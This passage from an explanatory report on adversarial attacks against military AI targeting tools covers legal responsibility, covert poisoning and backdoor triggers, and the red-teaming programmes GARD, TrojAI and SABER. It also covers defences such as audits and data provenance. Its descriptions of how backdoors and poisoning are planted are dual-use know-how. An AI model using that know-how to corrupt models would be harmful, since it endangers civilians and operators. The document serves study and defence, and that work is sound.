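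Other lawyers would hold the defender less responsible. The Oslo Manual, a non-binding text that a group of experts published in 2020, shifts an attacker's responsibility to someone who interferes with a weapon in order to hit chosen targets or cause indiscriminate strikes, but does not clearly do so when the person only foresees indiscriminate strikes. William Boothby, a legal scholar, thinks a defender does not become an attacker by turning violence away from its intended target without choosing where it goes, which he calls a "parry".

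In the Second World War, Britain used false intelligence reports to deceive Germany, which bombed civilian neighbourhoods by mistake as a result. Kwik presumes that the aim was to draw the bombs away from their real targets, not to have English homes destroyed. This seems to fit Boothby's idea of a parry well. If planners did the same to an AI tool today and could foresee where the bombs would fall, Kwik's test would make them responsible for weighing the harm.

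Kwik defends the stricter rule by arguing that even a careful user may be unable to detect an adversarial pattern before the weapon reacts to it. If the deceiver had no duty to weigh the harm, perhaps nobody would be able to weigh it. This argument is strongest for weapons that fire without review. An operator who checks each target can see that the supposed tank is a block of flats, so there is less reason to shift responsibility to the deceiver. The case for shifting it is stronger if the operator has only a few seconds to check, or sees a map symbol instead of the image.

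Even if the deceiver is held responsible, the weapon's owner still has to test the system, monitor it and step in if it begins to endanger civilians. A breach by one side doesn't excuse a breach by the other, so an army that knows its drones misidentify banners as tanks can't keep flying them over towns on the grounds that someone else hung the banners.

### Corrupting a model before a war

Poisoned training data fit this scheme less easily, because months may pass before the model causes harm. Kwik thinks poisoning is less likely than other methods to count as an attack, since the poisoner can rarely foresee when, where or how the enemy will use the model. Backdoors are the exception, because whoever plants one chooses when to show the trigger.

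In peacetime the rules for attacks generally don't apply. Conti, whose article for the Lieber Institute urges the United States to poison rivals' models covertly, relies instead on American law, which requires the president to approve such an action formally and notify Congress. Conti still advises planners to follow the main wartime principles by corrupting only systems with a military purpose and designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. A backdoor that made a detector report a tank whenever a white bar appeared would fail the standard for triggers if delivery vans also had white bars on their roofs.

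## Testing and protecting the operator and the tool together

An army can test its exposure to these deceptions by red-teaming, in which a team plays the adversary. If the target is only a model, the team alters the inputs and counts the model's mistakes. Testing a whole analysis unit also involves its sensors, its databases, its queue of flags and the people who review them, and the result that matters is how many wrong final decisions the unit makes.

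### What to count

Suppose a red team disguises launchers in 100 images, and the testers try several ways of working. These figures are invented.

| Way of working | Launchers missed |
|---|---|
| Tool alone | 40 |
| Operators alone | 12 |
| Operators see every image with the tool's answer | 16 |
| Operators see only the images that the tool flags | 46 |

Operators who see every image accept 10 of the tool's 40 misses and wrongly reject 6 of its 60 correct flags. Operators who see only flagged images cannot correct any of the 40 misses, and they reject the same 6 flags.

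A test of the model alone would give a figure of 40 regardless of how the unit worked. That figure overstates the danger to a unit that looks at every image and understates it for one that lets software screen the images. Testers also need the operators' score without the tool. In this example, the operators would have done slightly better with the tool switched off, which a commander would want to know during an attack.

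The result also depends on what the red team is allowed to change and who takes part. A team that may only alter image files won't discover that an outdated database entry can mislead both the software and its reviewers, as seems to have happened before the Minab strike. If engineers stand in for analysts, the result is a poor guide to how a tired analyst would act with 72 seconds for each decision.

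### An uncrewed boat at Plymouth

*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023), from the University of Plymouth, describes an early public attempt to test a whole system. The system was Bauza, an experimental Royal Navy boat that carries sensors for anti-submarine warfare. People can control it by satellite from an operations centre, or its software can steer it.

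Their method resembles an ordinary computer-security test. The testers agree with the owner on what they may attack and how much access they get, gather information about the system, and attack it. They then report the weaknesses, suggest repairs, and test again once the owner has made the repairs. To avoid wrecking Bauza, they tried attacks on its collision software using a smaller boat, Yellow Tin, which carried a mock-up of that software.

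Walter and colleagues found weaknesses to attacks ranging from data poisoning to adversarial patches, but withheld the full report to protect confidential information. They tested at sea because attacks often work differently there than in a laboratory. Light, reflections and other vessels affect what the camera records.

The satellite link can also fail for long periods, and the boat then has to drift or carry on without an operator. A test in which someone is always watching leaves out these periods, when deception would be easier.

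### GARD

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to build defences against broad categories of attack, whereas existing defences each tended to stop only one kind. DARPA's *GARD* calls the usual robustness tests simplistic and possibly irrelevant to security, and describes a scenario-based testbed as an alternative.

The programme's main public products are tools, including Armory, a platform for repeating tests of defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for attacking and defending models; and APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches work against object detectors. DARPA gives no figures there for how well GARD's defences performed, but researchers have published benchmark scores for some of them.

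DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office by March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing in 2025, because the work was ending. A DARPA official called the defences state of the art, but a good benchmark score doesn't measure how well a defence would protect a fielded detector. GARD concentrated on the software, so it didn't establish how operators would behave when a defence failed.

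### TrojAI

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI to find backdoors in models that others had trained. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian, similar to the disputed legal case of the automatic gun. IARPA says it wanted software that could find such faults quickly and reliably before anyone used the model.

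The programme began work in 2020, and its final report appeared in January 2026. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of finding a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers without running the model. It is fast, but works best when the model is small and the tester has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct the marking or phrase that sets off the backdoor. It needs far more computing, but was arguably the more successful method as models grew.

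The testers kept their evaluation models secret and ran each team's detector on them. They scored each detector on how well it ranked poisoned models above clean ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one test on language models, where the backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time, four teams scored 1.

A later check ran the four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An unreliable backdoor can still help an enemy with many launchers, since it might hide some of them each day. The earlier perfect scores could therefore give a buyer false confidence. In a test on models that answer questions about a text, however, the detectors did almost as well on weaker backdoors as on stronger ones.

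TrojAI also found that clean models can develop similar faults by themselves. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to identify cows by the grass. Detectors sometimes flagged these "natural trojans" as sabotage, and an enemy could exploit them without planting anything. An engineer who finds one therefore has a fault to repair but can't conclude from it that an attack occurred.

A detector would help operators more if it told them what marking to look for. A Carnegie Mellon team in the programme reconstructed triggers and used an image generator to make them easier to recognise. In a competition, 100 people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

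| Trigger | People who recognised it |
|---|---|
| Clownfish patch | 92% |
| Sandwich | 88% |
| Green star patch | 45% |
| Strawberry patch | 17% |
| Elephant-skin texture | 5% |
| Wood-grain texture | 5% |

If engineers recovered the white bar trigger from the poisoned vehicle detector described earlier, analysts could search old images for vehicles that carried the bar. A texture spread over the whole picture would be much harder to describe to analysts. The competitors also knew these triggers in advance, unlike an agency inspecting a suspicious model.

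Nobody in the programme found a dependable way to remove a backdoor. Reese and colleagues say that repairs can reduce the threat, but that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. An agency with another supplier may do better to replace the model. Reese and colleagues also judge that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs. The programme did not evaluate models much above seven billion parameters, so its best scores do not apply to the largest current models.

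### SABER

DARPA's next programme, SABER, comes closer to testing a system as an enemy would encounter it. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (DARPA, 2025) explains that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could inspect the model. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that testing had been "overly focused on the model" (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*).

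SABER's red team may attack at almost any point between the scene and the software's output. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) identifies eight points of attack, including the surroundings, sensors, stored data, model and live feed into the model. The team can combine adversarial patches, hacking and electronic warfare, but an attack counts only if it disrupts the AI, so simply cutting a radio link would not qualify.

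The rules also give attackers different amounts of knowledge about the system. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, ranging from full knowledge to presumably almost none. Comparing results across these levels would show how well secrecy protects a system. RAND could test this only on small pictures.

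The plan is for 24 months of work, with four experiments on a self-driving ground vehicle and then four on a drone. Bastian scores the red team's effectiveness, R, as:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T is the time needed to prepare the attack and C is its cost, with T and C on a common scale. The θs are weights that sum to 1. Suppose performance has a weight of 0.5 and time and cost 0.25 each. A cheap attack that slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, with T and C both at 0.4, gives an R of 2. So does an expensive attack that slows it to 4 kilometres an hour, with T and C both at 0.8.

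Counting cost makes sense because an enemy can repeat a cheap trick all along a road. But a commander would want to see the parts of the score separately, since a vehicle moving at 4 kilometres an hour may fail in a mission that one moving at 12 would complete. For the drone, the slides list mission failure under attack where the formula requires mission success. Followed literally, the slides would lower the red team's score as its attacks improved.

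The formula has no term for what people do. A few weeks after Bastian presented it, DARPA said in answers to prospective bidders that the red team's effectiveness would also depend on degrading the decisions of a "human on-the-loop", someone who supervises the machine and can step in. It is unclear how much those decisions count. The answers also exclude language models, so SABER will not test whether hidden instructions can corrupt an intelligence summary.

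DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER. The programme is classified, and participants need the agency's approval to publish. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that the company had received a $3.9 million contract for the work. DARPA's *SABER* still describes the operational risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown".

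None of these programmes set out to measure how imagery analysts work with a tool under attack. The 2025 experiment with West Point cadets did measure people's final decisions, but its AI gave wrong advice at random, not at moments chosen by an adversary. Testing analysts and their tool together would require an adversary and trained analysts in the same exercise. Until such results are public, the case for most defences rests on separate experiments and calculations.

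### Comparing sensors

A second sensor can catch a deception designed for the first. RAND pointed out, for example, that a printed patch does not affect a radar image. The main drawback is extra work for the operator.

In the launcher illustration, the tool flagged about 115 tiles after concealment, 15 of which contained launchers, and missed another 35 launchers. Suppose the unit runs a radar detector over the unflagged tiles, and the detector finds 80 per cent of the remaining launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the empty tiles. This adds 28 launchers and about 99 false alarms to the queue, which is now 242 tiles long. The operator can review only 150 of them, but reviewing in random order would still find about 27 launchers, well above the 15 in the original queue.

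The check fails if the deceiver has prepared for both sensors, for example by covering the launcher with a radar-absorbing net. It can also fail if a fusion system combines the sensors' reports into one score before anyone sees them. A camera that found nothing may then cancel out a radar detection, and the operator never learns that the two disagreed.

### Recording where data came from

A unit can keep a record of who collected each image or report, when, and what has happened to it since. If engineers discovered a backdoor and learned from the record that a contractor had added the 200 pictures with white bars, they could find everything else that contractor supplied and train a new model without any of it.

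Operators could also use the record to check whether two sources are independent. Five websites that copied one claim should count as one source, and so should two databases that draw on the same old survey. At Minab, a prominent date on the entry might have prompted someone to ask for a newer image.

Keeping these records takes work from everyone who handles the data, and the earliest entries are often missing. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to fully vet the public data and ready-made models it uses. Even a complete record proves only where a file came from, so it would not reveal that the launcher in a genuine satellite photograph is inflatable.

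### Checking what the tool did not flag

The most direct defence against hiding is to have people look at a random sample of the tiles that the tool passed over. The chance of finding at least one hidden launcher is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

Here N is the number of unflagged tiles, k is the number of launchers among them and n is the number of tiles in the sample. In the launcher illustration, 35 launchers are hidden among about 9,885 unflagged tiles. A sample of 810 tiles gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one launcher, assuming the reviewer recognises every launcher in the sample.

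Even without an attack, the tool misses five launchers, and the same check has about a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. A single find therefore does not prove deception. The number of finds is much more informative.

| Launchers found in 810 tiles | Chance with concealment | Chance without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 65% |
| Exactly one | 16% | 29% |
| Two or more | 79% | 6% |
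| Three or more | 56% | 0.5% |

Exactly one find is more likely without an attack than during one. Two or more finds are about 14 times as likely under concealment. They show that the tool is missing far more than usual, which is reason enough to stop relying on an empty screen. They don't show that an enemy is responsible, because fog or a bad software update could also have lowered the detection rate.

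The drawback is the labour, because checking 810 tiles at 150 per operator would take more than five operators. The operator in the illustration has time for only 35 more tiles after clearing the flags, which gives a 12 per cent chance of finding a hidden launcher. If the operator checked a fresh random 35 every day and nothing else changed, it would take 25 days for that chance to reach 95 per cent, and launchers could fire and leave long before then.

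Local knowledge can reduce the number of tiles analysts need to check. If they expect launchers to stay near roads, and 30 of the 35 are in the 2,000 tiles closest to a road, a random check of about 190 of those tiles gives the same 95 per cent chance. An enemy who learned the rule could park launchers elsewhere, so the unit would still need to check a few of the other tiles.

The audit also depends on the reviewer being able to spot disguised launchers. If the disguise hides half of them from people too, the chance of finding at least one in 810 tiles falls from 95 to about 77 per cent. If a net fooled every reviewer, the audit would find none, and only another kind of sensor or source would help.

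### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

A unit can ask operators to record their own judgement of an image before the software shows its answer. Operators then have to form a view from the image alone, and the unit gets a record of how often the tool changes their minds. This takes extra time on images where the tool's answer would have been enough.

In a normal queue, though, the operator already knows the tool's answer, because the queue contains only tiles the tool has flagged. To hide that answer, the unit would have to mix in unflagged tiles. Adding one for each of the 115 flags in the concealment example would bring the total to 230 tiles, well over the operator's limit. The added tiles would also serve as a small audit, with a 34 per cent chance of catching a hidden launcher.

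Making a judgment before seeing an AI's answer doesn't stop people from deferring to it afterwards. In experiments reported in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made their final decision. When the AI was wrong and they had initially disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 26 per cent of the time if their trust in it was high, and 8 per cent if their trust was lower. Everyone judged first, so the experiments can't show how much worse the doctors would have done without that step.

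### Adjusting the tool to the operator's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether software could correct for too much or too little trust in an AI. In each session, participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. Some were graduates answering science questions (about 30 people per group), and others were doctors diagnosing invented patients (20 per group). After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

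The simulated AI was right 71 per cent of the time in two of the settings. In the third, which also used science questions, it was right 64 per cent of the time and overstated its confidence. The software added reasons for the AI's answer when a participant's trust fell below 5, and gave reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8.

The researchers measured inappropriate reliance by adding the rate at which people adopted the AI's wrong answers to the rate at which they rejected its right ones. They counted only problems where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

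| When the software stepped in | Inappropriate reliance | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust below 5 | 9–38% lower | 10–19% higher |
| Trust above 8 | 19–36% lower | 8–20% higher |

The ranges cover the three settings. The often-quoted 38 per cent is the best result at moments of low trust, and the benefit over all disagreements was smaller. Giving reasons every time, regardless of the person's trust, worked less well. In the diagnosis task, always giving reasons in the AI's favour made decisions less accurate.

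Another test replaced the simulation with a small language model, Llama 3.1. At moments of low or high trust, the adjustments raised accuracy from 58.4 to 67.8 per cent. The effect is therefore less likely to have depended on the simulation, although each group had only 30 people.

An intelligence unit would have trouble copying the method. Its operators often don't learn the right answer for weeks, if ever, so their trust depends less on the tool's record. They would also have to keep reporting how much they trusted the tool. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from what happened during the session instead, but their formulas were poor at identifying moments of high and low trust.

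An enemy creates a more serious problem, because the operator may be right to distrust the tool. If someone has poisoned the tool and the operator starts to doubt it, the software would respond with reasons to believe it. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing the operator's trust with how trustworthy the assistant really is, but an attack makes that hard to know. Showing reasons against an answer is safer in this respect, though an attacker who controls the software could leave them out.

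A simpler measure also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. The software showed the AI's answer and made people wait ten seconds before deciding. When trust was low, a message saying that the AI was thinking had little effect. For a team of twenty who each take 72 seconds per decision, adding a ten-second pause to every decision would lower the team's hourly total from 1,000 to about 880.

### Settling disagreements

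A unit needs to decide beforehand what to do when the operator's judgment conflicts with the tool's output. Always following the tool would leave the operator no role in the decision, but always following the operator would mean sometimes rejecting a correct answer, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did.

The rule can depend on what is at stake. A flag from either the tool or the operator could be enough to keep searching a place, since a mistake would only waste some time. Before a strike, the unit could require both to agree and a separate source to confirm the target.

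Sending every disagreement to a second reader would take a lot of that reader's time. In the launcher illustration without deception, the operator correctly rejects about 100 of the tool's 145 flags, and each rejection is a disagreement. The second reader would have two-thirds of a full workload, spent on images that are nearly all empty. The unit could refer only the rejected flags with high confidence scores, but an enemy could then fill the second reader's queue with high-scoring decoys.

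When a deception fools both the operator and the tool, only the separate source can stop the strike.

### Practice in overriding the tool

Staff can also practise rejecting bad advice, as PLA Daily has proposed for Chinese officers. They need to see realistic failures, which take time and staged material to prepare. If the tool fails too often in an exercise, staff can learn the wrong habit.

Suppose trained operators overrule 80 per cent of the tool's wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. In an exercise with 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones, they correct 40 mistakes and introduce 5, so their overruling appears to help. In service, the tool might be wrong only 5 times in 100. The same operators would then correct 4 mistakes and introduce 9 or 10, so the unit would make fewer errors if they accepted every answer.

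An exercise with a realistic mix avoids this, but 100 images would contain only five wrong answers, far too few to judge one operator. The unit could instead slip known test images into daily work over several months and count both kinds of error. Someone would then have to remove each test image from the system before it reached a commander as a real target.
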